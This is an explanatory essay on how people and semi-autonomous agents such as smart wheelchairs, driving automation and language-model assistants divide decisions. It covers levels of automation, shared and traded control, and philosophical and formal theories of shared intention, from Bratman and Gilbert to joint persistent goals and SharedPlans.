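# How people and semi-autonomous agents share intentions, negotiate goals and transfer decisions

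## What is a semi-autonomous agent, and how are decisions divided between it and a person?

A semi-autonomous agent is a machine that makes some of the decisions in a task without asking and depends on a person for the others. Examples include a powered wheelchair that steers around furniture while its user picks the destination, a car that holds its lane on the motorway while the driver watches, and an underwater robot that grips a valve on a command from a ship. A more recent example is the language-model assistant, which is software built on a model that produces text, with access to tools such as a calendar or a web browser. It might draft a person's emails and wait for approval before sending them.

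The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and finds that it continues among the leading AI companies. OpenAI emphasizes that agents accomplish tasks independently on someone's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and tool use. Both definitions focus on what the machine does alone, but with a semi-autonomous agent, the part left to the person matters just as much.

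Suppose a woman drives a powered wheelchair with a joystick. Her hands shake, so the chair has sensors that detect walls and doorways, and software that can correct her steering. She faces two doors close together, one to the kitchen and one to the bathroom, and pushes the joystick roughly between them. The software can compute a safe path through either door, but only she knows which room she wants.

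Suppose a man asks a language-model assistant to organise a busy week. The assistant can read his calendar and email, move appointments and send messages. On Tuesday a budget meeting overlaps with a client call. He sees the dentist on Wednesday morning, and a report is due on Thursday that he has set aside no time to write. He has also promised his daughter that he will be at her school concert on Friday evening, but the promise is not in his calendar.

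A goal is a state that someone wants to bring about, such as being in the kitchen or having the report done by Thursday. A plan is an ordered set of steps for reaching a goal, such as slowing down, lining up with the left doorway and going through it. Authority is the right to make a decision or overrule the other party's, and responsibility is the obligation to answer for the outcome.

Autonomy is harder to define because the word covers two things. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) separates self-sufficiency, how far a machine can operate without outside help, from self-directedness, how far it is free of outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner is fairly self-sufficient, since it can clean a room unaided. The wheelchair might be able to drive itself to any room in the house but have no permission to choose which one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*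 (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, and separates this from the range of things the agent can do. A program that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator is therefore more autonomous than a far more capable one that stops to ask at every step.

### Shared, traded and supervisory control

Shared control broadly means that a person and an agent both influence the same task, and more narrowly that both act on it at the same moment. The wheelchair is a standard example. As Cimolino and Graham explain in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2022), the user sends commands through the joystick, the software sends its own, and the system turns both into a single command to the wheels. If the user steers into traffic by mistake, the software can turn the chair along the pavement instead. The rule that produces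 the single command is called arbitration.

Under traded control, the person and the agent take turns, and only one of them steers at a time. Suppose the woman drives down the hall herself, stops in front of the kitchen and presses a button. The chair then drives itself through the doorway, stops, and returns control to her.

Under supervisory control, the agent acts while the person watches and can step in. Cimolino and Graham describe how Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot drives from the motorway on-ramp to the off-ramp while the driver must supervise in case of an emergency. The journey also involves traded control, because the driver handles the roads before and after the motorway. Usage of these terms varies, and Cimolino and Graham classify the Tesla feature as shared control in the broad sense because the driver and the software operate the same car through the same controls.

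The software can also monitor the person. Cimolino and Graham surveyed 55 systems, and in all nine that were mobility aids, the software monitors the user. In four of the nine driving systems, the driver monitors the software. This is because smart wheelchairs are meant for people who have trouble avoiding obstacles, whereas designers of driving automation expect the driver to catch what the software misses.

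### Ten levels for one decision

The best-known scheme for dividing a decision between a person and a computer came from work on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, wanted some of the benefits of automation but thought nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could work on the seabed alone. They set out the options from doing everything by hand to leaving everything to the computer. Their table ran to three pages, and later authors usually reproduce a condensed list of ten lines. The list below applies the scheme to one decision from the busy week, what to do about the clash on Tuesday.

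| Level | What the computer does | The clash on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The man rearranges the calendar himself |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of options | The assistant lists both appointments and every free slot for each |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists three workable moves |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It suggests moving the budget meeting to Wednesday afternoon |
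| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | It moves the meeting once he says yes |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | It moves the meeting at noon unless he objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It moves the meeting and tells him |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It moves the meeting and explains if he asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It moves the meeting and tells him only if its own rules rate the change as important |
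| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | It moves the meeting whatever he says |

If the man doesn't reply, perhaps because he is on a train with no signal, the agent makes the move at level 6 but not at level 5.

The wheelchair fits the list less neatly. With only two doors, levels 2 and 3 are hardly different. At level 5, a screen might highlight the kitchen and wait for her to press it. At level 6, the chair might start turning left after three seconds unless she pulls back. But the chair also corrects her steering many times a second without asking, which puts the steering at level 7 or higher while the choice of door stays at level 1. A level therefore describes one decision, and one machine can operate at several levels at once. Johnson and colleagues point out that the title of Sheridan and Verplank's original table restricts it to "a single elemental decisive step".

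### Four stages, three kinds of decision, five roles

Designers can automate the gathering of facts before a decision, the decision itself, or the action that follows. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sought an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate, and how far. They distinguished four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Each stage can range independently from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has a level for each stage instead of the single number the older list would give it.

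For the wheelchair, acquisition is largely automatic because the sensors measure the doorways, though the woman is looking too. Analysis is partly automatic because the software can work out which gaps are wide enough and perhaps estimate which door she is aiming for. She selects the door, and the motors and steering correction do most of the implementation. The assistant reads the calendar and the mail and finds the clashes, so acquisition and analysis are almost entirely automatic. Selection is partly automatic if the assistant proposes and he approves, and implementation is automatic once he has said yes.

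The early stages deserve more attention than they usually get because they can determine the outcome of the later ones. The assistant never learns of the promise about the concert, so its proposal to finish the report on Friday evening may look faultless, and the man may approve it if he is in a hurry. Parasuraman and colleagues make the related point that automation changes what people do as well as taking over some of their work. The man now checks the assistant's plan for his week instead of making his own, and to check it well he needs information he may have stopped looking at.

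Decisions can also be divided by level, from turning a wheel up to choosing the purpose of the trip. *Towards A Multidimensional Perspective on Shared Autonomy* (Schilling, Kopp and colleagues, 2016) uses three layers from earlier work by Gransche and colleagues. The lowest is selecting means, or carrying out actions, the middle is planning, and the highest is choosing intentions, or goals. When a machine is purely remote-controlled, the person decides on all three layers. As the machine becomes more autonomous, the hand-over point moves up, so that the machine first selects its own means and later perhaps makes its own plans.

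In this scheme, the woman chooses the goal (the kitchen), the software may plan the line of approach, and they share the action. But she can communicate with the software only through the joystick, which works on the bottom layer, so it has to infer her goal from a series of small pushes. The man, by contrast, gives the assistant goals and leaves the plan and the individual messages to it, but the assistant cannot tell from "organise my week" whether the report matters more than the dentist, and he may not have decided that himself.

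The layers are also not fully separate. In a later editorial, *Shared Autonomy*, Schilling, Burgard and colleagues (2019) stress that coordination about plans and goals always needs grounding in the lower layers of action. In one system they describe, a surveillance robot plans its own route and a person who knows the territory gives feedback on it. The person can ignore the details of collision avoidance but still needs to see the current route and have a way to change it.

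For language-model agents, Feng and colleagues rank the arrangements by the role the user plays. They keep the model, its tools and the user's request fixed and vary only the design. Their scheme carries over easily to the busy week:

- **Operator:** the man makes the plan, and the assistant finds a free slot when he asks for one.
- **Collaborator:** they draft the plan together and split the work, and he can edit or take over any part of it.
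- **Consultant:** the assistant leads and asks about his preferences. He can comment, pause the work or request changes, but may have no way to take it over directly.
- **Approver:** he hears from the assistant only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a step that requires his sign-off.
- **Observer:** he can read a log of what it did, and he has an off switch.

The same software could operate at any of these levels, which is why Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from capability. To measure autonomy, they propose running an agent on a task alone, then adding user involvement round by round until it reaches a set success rate. The least involvement needed determines the agent's level. But a better model in the same design will need less help and be rated more autonomous, so the test partly measures capability as well as design.

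### What levels leave out

Johnson and colleagues object to ladders of this kind altogether. They argue that the levels track the machine's independence and leave out how much the machine and the person depend on each other.

A single number for autonomy combines self-sufficiency and self-direction, which a designer needs to know separately. A machine at roughly level 6 might be able to find the options, select one and act, but do each only at a person's request. It is fully self-sufficient and has no self-direction, and calling it "semi-autonomous" hides that difference. The order of the levels is also doubtful. Fetching the options ranks below choosing among them, but if the machine filters what it fetches and the person has no other view of the options, it is hard to say which of them has more control over the decision. For example, a level 3 assistant that shows only three of thirty possible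 moves has already made most of the decision.

Whether a machine counts as fully autonomous also depends on how its task is defined. The cars in the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles run by the US defence research agency DARPA, were meant to complete the course fully autonomously, but they could not have done a larger task such as fetching groceries. Some entrants could follow a road but not cope with traffic, so they were fully autonomous only if the task was to follow an empty road. Johnson and colleagues observe that almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is small enough.

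The list also describes decisions as passing back and forth, while people who work together mostly act at the same time. Level 6 depends on a person who follows what the machine is about to do and can stop it, but the underlying table of functions doesn't include stopping.

Their alternative is to write down, for each step, what each party needs from the other. Suppose a designer lets the computer go straight from finding options to selecting one, without waiting for a request. This is a move up the ladder, but their chart shows the designer that the person can no longer start or direct the selection and no longer sees the options. It may still be the right design despite these losses.

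Some of the dependence is "soft", meaning help that the task does not strictly require. People often give this kind of help, such as when they say they are running late or warn a colleague about a step. An assistant that moves the client call correctly has done its job, but a good secretary would also mention that this client has already had to reschedule twice. An assistant that does this is placed at the same level as one that only moves the call.

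Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Coactive Design*, turn this into a method for building agents. An agent fit for joint work, they contend, needs awareness of the interdependence in the activity, must take it into account, and must be capable of supporting it. They borrow an example from the psycholinguist Herbert Clark: a musician who plays a piece as a solo and then as half of a duet plays the same notes by a very different process. The requirement runs in both directions. If a person needs to know an agent's status, the agent must be able to report it, and if she can help with navigation, the navigation software must be able to accept help. The woman relies on the chair for the distance to the door frame, and the chair relies on her for the choice of door. Engineers could make its solo navigation superb, forget to give her a way to indicate "the other one", and end up with a more autonomous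 chair that serves her worse. (Whether any of this amounts to a shared intention, in the sense philosophers give the term, is a separate matter.)

As Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, a fair part of the objection applies to the condensed list rather than to Sheridan and Verplank's original, which set the person's functions beside the computer's and drew arrows between them. The scheme of Feng and colleagues also includes the user, naming a role for them at each level. Yet it supports the main complaint. By their own account, communication between user and agent is richest at level 2, where the user is a collaborator, and the user's part shrinks at higher levels. Interdependence therefore peaks near the bottom of the scale, which the level number alone does not show.

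Human factors researchers also disagree about whether levels of automation predict anything. David Kaber questioned the evidence for them and their use in design. Jamieson and Skraaning largely agree with him about the evidence. They argue that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, in which case the models' predictions don't match real-life observations. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replies that the underlying model, a trade-off between the benefits and drawbacks of more automation, can address some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplify parts of it and elaborate others.

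Levels are safer to use as labels, when people need a shared shorthand for how much a machine does unasked. The engineering body SAE grades driving automation this way, and regulators and industry rely on its grades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five user roles to sort a company's in-house AI agents by risk, with stricter controls for higher autonomy. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels for software work and maps them back to the 1978 scale. An interdependence chart is better for designing the joint work itself, but it would work badly for these purposes because someone has to draw a new one for every task and it gives no grade to write into a rule.

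### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Even after a designer has settled who makes each decision, it remains open whether that party is able to make it, has the right to, and will have to answer for it. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues relate these ideas to the demand that people keep meaningful control over machines in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*. Ability means having the skill, information and time to perceive a situation, choose well and act. Control is the influence a party actually exerts on what happens, so someone may have the ability and authority to steer without being in control.

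A sensible division keeps ability, authority, control and responsibility aligned. Nobody should have authority over a decision they are unable to make, or bear responsibility for one they had neither the authority nor the ability to affect. In a fixed task, a designer can arrange this once. But when a decision moves from one party to the other, the four change at different speeds. Control can pass almost instantly. Ability depends on the circumstances, and a person who has been looking elsewhere needs time to recover it. Designers and lawmakers fix most of the authority in advance. People also assign some responsibility beforehand, but much of the argument about it happens after something has gone wrong.

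For example, a semi-autonomous wheelchair takes over the steering at the kitchen door, and low sun through the window blinds its sensor. The chair still has control, and its designer gave it authority over this stretch, but it has lost the ability to steer safely. The woman in the chair has that ability because she can see the door frame coming, and she may also have the authority to override the chair. But she has no control if the override is a small button that her shaking hand cannot find.

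The gap is less obvious with the assistant. It presents fourteen changes to the week above a single "approve" button, and the man has ninety seconds before his train. He has full authority, and most people would say he has the responsibility too, but he can't judge fourteen changes in that time.

Designers sometimes deliberately accept a mismatch between authority and ability. An emergency braking system acts because the driver is too slow, but the driver may keep the right to override it, so for a second or two his authority exceeds his ability. Without that right, he would have no remedy when the car brakes hard for a plastic bag. The example also involves the authority to change who is in control. A wheelchair may have permission to steer when asked, but only to suggest taking over the steering, not to do so on its own. The rules for when an agent should hand over or take over control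 depend on this second-order permission.

Both parties also need to track correctly who has control. If the woman relies on the chair to steer while the software is waiting for her joystick input, neither steers, and if both try to steer, their commands can conflict. Users of language-model agents have shown the same confusion. Lassiter and Bent report a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over. Some also hesitated to issue a prompt because they were unsure how much the agent would do with it, which Shome and colleagues called "prompt gambling".

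## What does it mean to share an intention?

People can act at the same time and place, and reach the same result, without doing anything together. The philosopher John Searle imagines people scattered about a park who all run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. They avoid colliding, but each would have run there anyway. He then imagines the same people making the same movements as part of an outdoor dance. Only the dancers are doing something together. Since the movements are the same, Searle concludes that the difference lies in what the people intend, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains. Each person running from the rain has the intention "I am running to the shelter". A dancer has that intention too, but only because of another intention about what "we" are doing.

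Most philosophers who write about acting together agree that it involves a shared intention, but disagree about what that is. Michael Bratman builds it from the ordinary intentions of individuals. John Searle thinks it takes a special kind of intention, and Margaret Gilbert thinks it takes a commitment that the parties hold jointly. The differences are easiest to see when partners agree on a goal and then disagree about the details. Suppose Ruth and Carl agree to paint their house without mentioning a colour, and Ruth has green in mind while Carl has purple.

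### Bratman's conditions

Bratman's *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022) starts with how one person plans. Someone who intends to visit her sister in Boston next month has usually not worked out how she will get from the airport to the house. Her plan is partial, but it already constrains her. She has to find the means in time, such as a plane ticket, and rule out anything that conflicts with the visit, such as a trip to Paris the same week. She also shouldn't keep reconsidering the visit without new information. Merely wanting something doesn't impose these requirements. As Bratman (2008) points out in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, people often want things they know they cannot have together.

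Bratman argues that a shared intention does for two people roughly what an intention does for one. It coordinates what they do, coordinates how they plan, and structures their bargaining over how to carry out the activity. The course notes *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* give the example of two people who intend to cook dinner together. They prepare the ingredients in the right order, and each brings things the other lacks. When they discuss what to cook, they take it as settled that they will cook together.

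Bratman then looks for a set of individual attitudes that would do these jobs in two reasonably rational people. His list has varied in length over the years, but its core has stayed the same.

First, Ruth and Carl each intend that *they* paint the house. Ruth's intention covers Carl's painting as well as her own, so she does more than expect him to paint and work around him. Because she intends his part too, she must also look for means for it. If his ladder is too short and she has a longer one, she has a reason to lend it, at least if she can easily spare it. "Paint the house" needs a thin meaning here that would also fit two contractors who ignored each other on opposite walls. Otherwise the definition would already contain the idea of acting together that it is supposed to explain.

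Each also intends that they do it partly through the other's intention. Bratman (2014) excludes the "mafia sense" of going to San Francisco together, in which one traveller throws the other into the boot of the car. Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, gives another example of people who leave out each other's intentions. Four neighbours with flats around a courtyard are each preparing the national anthem for an audition. Each knows that the other three practise at six with their windows open, and decides to sing along so that all four sing it together. But none realises that the others know about the rest. They do sing together, but they don't share an intention to do so.

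Bratman's next condition is that each party intends their subplans to mesh. A subplan is a party's plan for how it will do its share, and subplans mesh when the parties could carry out all of them successfully. If one person means to go to New York by train and the other by car, their subplans don't mesh. The condition rules out one person tricking the other onto the train.

The intentions must also depend on each other, in that each person keeps the intention only as long as the other does. The reasons can vary: Romeo sees no point in going without Juliet, one piano mover can't lift the piano alone, and people who have exchanged assurances may have a duty to continue. This condition helps with an objection from the philosopher David Velleman. Intending something means settling that it will happen, but whether Carl paints is for Carl to settle, so it is unclear how Ruth can intend that they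 both paint. Bratman answers that if Ruth knows Carl will keep his intention as long as she keeps hers, her intention helps settle the matter without taking the decision away from him, and the same holds for his. Critics wonder whether this makes Ruth treat Carl a little like the weather, as something to predict before making plans. But people often predict what their friends will freely do, and Carl still chooses to keep his word even if Ruth predicts that he will.

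All of this has to be common knowledge between them, meaning that each knows it and is in a position to know that the other does too. Without this, they could hardly plan the work as something they are both going to do. Finally, as they work, each has to respond to the other in ways that serve the joint activity. If Ruth reaches the corner early, Carl might leave her the next wall and start on the window frames. Two soldiers fighting to the death also respond closely to each other, but their responses serve no joint aim.

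The conditions require much more than coordination. Bratman imagines two friends walking down Fifth Avenue with a stranger beside them. All three keep roughly the same pace without bumping into each other, and each is doing the best he can given what the others are doing, which they can all see. In game theory this is an equilibrium. But the stranger might be looking for a way to hold the friends up. He expects all three to keep walking side by side, but he doesn't intend it, and he has no reason to help if one of them trips.

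Bratman first offered his conditions as necessary and sufficient for a shared intention, but later claimed only that they are sufficient. Other arrangements of attitudes might serve the same functions.

### Why negotiation is part of sharing an intention

Ruth's and Carl's subplans clash, since they can't paint the house both green all over and purple all over. They can still share an intention to paint it, because the condition concerns what they intend about their subplans, and Bratman notes that the subplans need not mesh yet. If each intends that the subplans will mesh, Ruth and Carl already share the intention at breakfast, before they have agreed on a colour.

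The intention then puts both of them under pressure to settle the colour. Ruth intends that they paint the house, so she has to work out the means, including a colour. She also intends that they do it through subplans that fit together, so she can't just order green paint and hope that Carl gives in. Carl is in the same position. Both can meet these requirements only if at least one of them changes a subplan, and the obvious way to arrange that is to talk. They might paint the walls green and the door purple, or Carl might accept green in return for choosing the colours indoors.

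On this account, bargaining is a normal part of sharing an intention, and disagreement about means does not show that the intention has failed. People settle on ends before means because they have limited time and information, and two people will often fill in the details differently. Sharing an intention narrows the discussion because both people take the joint project as given. Ruth and Carl are no longer discussing whether to paint, or whether one of them should do it alone.

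They don't need the same reasons for painting, either. In Bratman's example, one person paints because he can't stand the old colour and the other because she can't stand the mildew. Having different reasons can make bargaining easier. If Ruth mainly wants to get rid of the mildew, she may give up green quite readily once Carl agrees to a mould-resistant paint. But each has to learn what the other cares about, and they learn very little about that from "let's paint the house".

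Ludwig, who accepts most of the theory, doubts that subplans need to mesh in every detail. In his example, Sue and Jake agree to paint half a house each, starting on opposite sides and working clockwise. They misunderstand each other slightly, and Jake starts further round than Sue thinks. Each paints until reaching the place where the other began. Their subplans never fully meshed, but they intentionally painted the house together. Siblings can also work together while one occasionally sabotages the other's contribution to avoid being outshone.

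But people's plans must mesh to some extent for them to share an intention. Ludwig imagines two gangsters in Miami who each have orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Their plans mesh until they meet in a deserted lot, where each intends to put the other in the boot of his car. They don't share an intention to go to New York. Ludwig suggests allowing a margin for error, but admits that he doesn't know exactly how much mismatch it should permit. So Ruth and Carl don't have to agree on every brushstroke, but a wrong guess about the colour is probably outside the margin.

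### The same house under Searle and Gilbert

In *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990), Searle treats collective intentions as primitive, meaning that no combination of "I intend" statements adds up to "we intend". He gives the example of business school graduates who have all learned that pursuing their own interests benefits humanity through Adam Smith's invisible hand. Each intends to do his part in helping humanity by getting rich, and may also believe that the others are doing the same. They still don't seem to be helping humanity together, because they aren't cooperating. An analysis of "we intend" could exclude this case by requiring each person to intend to do his part *in a shared activity*, but it would then assume what it was meant to explain.

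Searle's we-intention is still a state of one person's mind, and he allows that someone could have it even if nobody else shares it. A man pushing a stalled car may think "we are pushing the car" when the person beside him is only stretching before a run, or is a hallucination.

Ruth and Carl may each have a we-intention to paint the house, and mean the same two people by "we", without having agreed on a colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that two people whose intentions match in this way still don't share an intention if they disagree about how to proceed or give each other's intentions no weight. An account of shared intention therefore needs to include more about how the two intentions relate than Searle's does. His theory captures what is different about Ruth's state of mind as she sets up the ladder, but it doesn't explain why she in particular should ask Carl about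 the paint.

Gilbert locates a shared intention in a joint commitment between the parties rather than in their separate minds. They make this commitment when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together. An exchange such as "Shall we paint the house?" "Yes, let's" is enough. After that, neither can change the commitment, cancel it or leave without the other's agreement, unless they arranged otherwise beforehand. In Gilbert's best-known example, a man and a woman are out for a walk together. If he goes so fast that she can't keep up, she is entitled to rebuke him, and Gilbert takes this to show that he owed it to her to walk at a pace they could both keep.

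Gilbert also thinks a shared intention can outlast the personal intentions behind it. Two hikers agree to climb to the top of a hill. On the way up, each privately decides to go only halfway and puts off mentioning it. If a passer-by asks how far they intend to go, she thinks "to the top" is still the correct answer. The hikers no longer meet Bratman's conditions, because neither still intends that they reach the top, so his account gives no grounds for that answer. It doesn't rule the answer out either, since he claims only that the conditions are sufficient.

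Gilbert's account also leaves the colour open, since Ruth and Carl committed themselves only to painting the house, but it changes how they may argue about the colour. If Ruth makes a reasonable proposal, Carl is under some pressure not to reject it on a whim. If he says "purple, or I'm out", he is threatening to end a commitment that he has no power to end alone. He can put down his brush and leave, but Ruth would then have standing to rebuke him, even if nobody had spent any money.

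For Bratman, Carl would not automatically wrong Ruth by leaving. He might wrong her if she had already paid for scaffolding because he had assured her he would help, but his duty would then come from the ordinary morality of promises and reliance. If he left while still intending that they paint the house, he would also be irrational, but that would not by itself mean he owed her anything.

Bratman thinks people could share an intention without a duty to continue, and he gives cases where obligation seems out of place. In one, two people meet by accident in the street, walk together briefly and part. In others, one person coerces another into a joint activity, or the activity is ethnic cleansing. In another, two admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, sing a duet after each has declared "no obligations". Gilbert replies that the singers have made a side agreement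 to release each other, and that accomplices in a crime do owe each other something, though not in the moral sense that would make it right to go ahead. Her reply keeps the obligation but makes it hard to say what kind it is. Some critics suspect that "joint commitment" renames the obligation without explaining it. Others think the account is circular, because openly expressing readiness to each other already looks like a shared activity.

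Gilbert's strongest point concerns bargaining, which Bratman himself treats as the job of shared intention to support. She argues that a joint commitment gives bargaining a more stable framework than personal intentions do, because anyone can drop a personal intention at will. If Ruth and Carl are painting a house together and Ruth knows that Carl may leave whenever the discussion goes against him, she has to treat each of his preferences as a possible condition of his staying. Bratman can point to the rational pressure against reconsidering plans for no reason, and to the promises that usually accompany real agreements. These are probably enough for most people painting a house together. Still, the more the parties have invested before they settle the details, the more they need some rule about leaving, whether it comes from the shared intention itself or from a promise added to it.

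Several philosophers prefer a weaker rule than Gilbert's. Abraham Roth, for instance, suggests that either participant may revise the plan when circumstances change, and that the other should go along unless she thinks the revision is a mistake. This seems about right if Carl finds rot in the window frames and postpones the painting. It seems less attractive if he merely claims that circumstances now require a different color.

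### Young children and unequal partners

Bratman's conditions look demanding because Ruth has to have intentions about Carl's intentions and about how their plans fit together, and these have to be common knowledge between them. Young children build towers and play pretend games with others well before they can reason reliably about what other people believe. Philosophers including Deborah Tollefsen have asked whether the theory can account for these children's joint activities.

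The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who compares young children with great apes, calls the capacity to take part in such activities shared intentionality. In his view, collaboration requires a joint goal and a joint commitment. In experiments he ran with colleagues, toddlers often tried to draw an adult back in when the adult stopped partway through a joint game. Bratman cites Tomasello's work on great apes to show that a creature might plan for itself and still be unable to share an intention. Toddlers present the opposite problem, since they seem to share intentions but plan very little.

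Bratman replies, about "limited minds like ours" rather than children in particular, that the complicated contents may be implicit. A person can consciously think something as simple as "we're doing this", as long as she tends to adjust to her partner and reacts with something like "oh darn it!" when she fails to support him. This plausibly covers a four-year-old who moves over to make room for a friend's blocks. Bratman adds that his conditions are only sufficient, so other psychological mechanisms could also underlie shared intention. This means that no case involving children can be a counterexample to his theory, but it leaves their case to some other account.

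Another objection is that the theory applies only to what Bratman calls modest sociality, small-scale joint activity in which neither party has authority over the other. It covers a duet, but not an orchestra with a conductor or a school trip led by a teacher. This excludes many ordinary working relationships, including most of those between a person and a semi-autonomous agent, because the person can usually overrule the agent and switch it off.

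Bratman defends the restriction as a way to understand the simple case first, which he thinks may later help explain larger structures such as law and democracy. Scott Shapiro doubts that accounts built on duets and house-painting can explain what he calls massively shared agency, in which many people contribute to something like Wikipedia or open-access software. Butterfill (2025) argues that the rival theories each fit different phenomena, so an account of two people walking together need not also fit a large organisation. Gilbert can explain authority more directly, because in her account people can jointly commit to accepting someone's decisions.

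The objection is weaker when the authority covers only some decisions. Suppose Ruth owns the house and Carl is a friend who has offered to help. She can choose green without consulting him, so they don't bargain over the colour. They still have to work out when to start and who goes up the ladder, and he can refuse to paint in the rain. Most of Bratman's conditions could hold for these remaining decisions. But if Ruth decided everything and Carl only carried out instructions, they would have nothing to bargain over, and a shared intention would have only two of its three jobs to do.

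### The convoy and the duty to tell

Around 1990, computer scientists began to express joint intention in formal logic, partly to help build programs that could cooperate. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic act at the same time and coordinate through signs and rules, but they are not working as a team. Members of a team, such as a convoy, accept some overhead, and in return they can keep sharing the work despite certain failures and misunderstandings.

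*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes two people driving in convoy. The leader is supposed to show the follower the way until the follower knows how to get home. Suppose each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this.

The arrangement can fail in several ways. The leader may realise that he doesn't know where the follower lives and rationally give up his goal as impossible. Nothing in the arrangement then stops him from speeding away. Or the follower may recognise a road and pull over to enjoy the view, since he has achieved his goal.

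Even if neither happens, each driver can suspect that one has, so two considerate drivers who both want the convoy to succeed can still lose each other. When the leader makes an unexpected turn, the follower may conclude that the leader is lost and start looking for another way home. If the follower stops because of engine trouble, the leader may think the follower now knows the way and drive on. The follower might then be afraid to stop at all, because he can't be sure how the leader will interpret it.

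Levesque and colleagues start their account of shared intention with the persistent goal of a single agent. An agent has a persistent goal *p* if it believes that *p* is not yet true and wants *p* to become true. It must also keep wanting this until it believes that *p* has come true, that *p* never will, or that its reason *q* for wanting *p* no longer holds.

This definition can't be extended to a team just by replacing each belief with a mutual belief, meaning that both members believe it, both believe that the other does, and so on. If one member privately discovers that *p* is impossible, he drops the goal, so the two no longer mutually have it. Yet under the extended definition, the mutual goal lasts until they both know *p* is impossible, and the other member doesn't know yet.

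Their solution is a weak goal. A party has a weak goal *p* if one of these holds:

- It doesn't believe that *p* is true yet, and wants it to become true.
- It believes that *p* is true, and wants both parties to believe this mutually.
- It believes that *p* will never be true, and wants both parties to believe this mutually.

Two parties *x* and *y* then have a joint persistent goal (JPG) under the following definition:

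JPG(x, y, p, q) = MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ UNTIL( MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q), WMG(p) )

MB stands for mutual belief between *x* and *y*, and □¬p means that *p* will never be true. MG(p) means they mutually believe that both want *p*, and WMG(p) means they mutually believe that both have *p* as a weak goal. In words, both parties know that the goal is unmet and that they both want it. Until they mutually believe that it has been met, is impossible or has lost its point, each can count on the other to be either working towards it or trying to report that it is met or impossible.

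The duty to tell follows from this definition. When the follower recognises the road, he can stop following, but he must tell the leader, perhaps by flashing his headlights. If the leader realises he is lost, he may stop leading, but he can't drive away without telling the follower. The false alarms also become less dangerous. If the follower stops without signalling, the leader won't assume that the follower knows the way, so the follower can deal with his engine.

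Strictly, the joint persistent goal ends the moment one party learns that the goal is met or impossible, because that party no longer wants to bring it about. But that party is still committed to informing the other. Levesque and colleagues prove this on the assumption that the party won't change its mind about what it has learned. They think it explains why contracts normally specify something to deliver, because each side has to show the other that the work is done. They define a joint intention as a joint persistent goal to perform an action while mutually believing that they are performing it. This definition predicts signals such as "Ready" at the start and "uh-huh" along the way.

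The theory assumes that the parties can always establish mutual belief eventually, so it doesn't cover what the follower should do when his headlights are broken. It also makes joint commitment fragile. If either driver suspects the other's aims, or merely believes that the other suspects his, they lack the required mutual belief and so have no joint commitment.

The theory is closer to Gilbert's view than to Bratman's on when a party can leave a joint commitment. A party that finds the goal impossible can give it up without permission, but it can't end the commitment just because it has changed its mind. The parties can use the condition *q* as an escape clause, for example by making the commitment expire on a set date or when they reach a disagreement they can't resolve. They then have to mutually believe that the condition has been met, which Levesque and colleagues describe as an agreement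 to dissolve the commitment.

A designer could build in the duty to tell a partner when a goal can't be met without deciding whether the machine has intentions in a philosopher's sense. An assistant that couldn't find a free slot for the client call would then have to say so rather than leave the call where it was. Under the same rule, if Carl hears that the walls are too damp to hold paint, he has to tell Ruth before she spends Saturday trying to paint them. But the rule doesn't help them choose a colour, because their joint goal is only that the house be painted.

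### SharedPlans

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, study what happens between agreeing on a goal and reaching it. Their model, SharedPlans, defines the beliefs and intentions a group needs for a collaborative plan. In their main example, Kate and Dan are making dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. Kate knows she will make mushroom puffs but hasn't chosen a recipe. Neither needs to know every detail of the other's cooking, but they can't both use the same pan at the same time, and if one of them sees such a conflict coming, they have to talk about it. Both have to know how they will make the dessert.

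The members of a group with a SharedPlan have a mutual belief about the recipe, Grosz and Kraus's word for a way of performing an action. Each member intends that the group perform the action and that the others succeed in their parts. The members also have individual or shared plans for the parts. In a full SharedPlan all of this is worked out, while in a partial one the members may know only some of the steps or may not have decided who will do what. They start with a partial plan and complete it over time, often while acting on it, and they may have to revise it when a belief turns out to be false.

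An earlier version of the model, by Grosz and Candace Sidner, did not adequately include a commitment to the other party's success. In the convoy, a leader who intended only to do his own part could drive through a traffic light as it turned red and still be leading. Because he also intends that the follower succeed, he has a reason to stop at the light or wait on the other side. If the drivers have agreed who leads and who follows but haven't chosen a route or decided where to stop for petrol, they have a partial SharedPlan. When the follower runs low on petrol, the missing part becomes urgent and they have to settle it together. The joint persistent goal determines when they must report that the convoy has succeeded or failed, and the SharedPlan lets them treat the undecided route as unfinished work.

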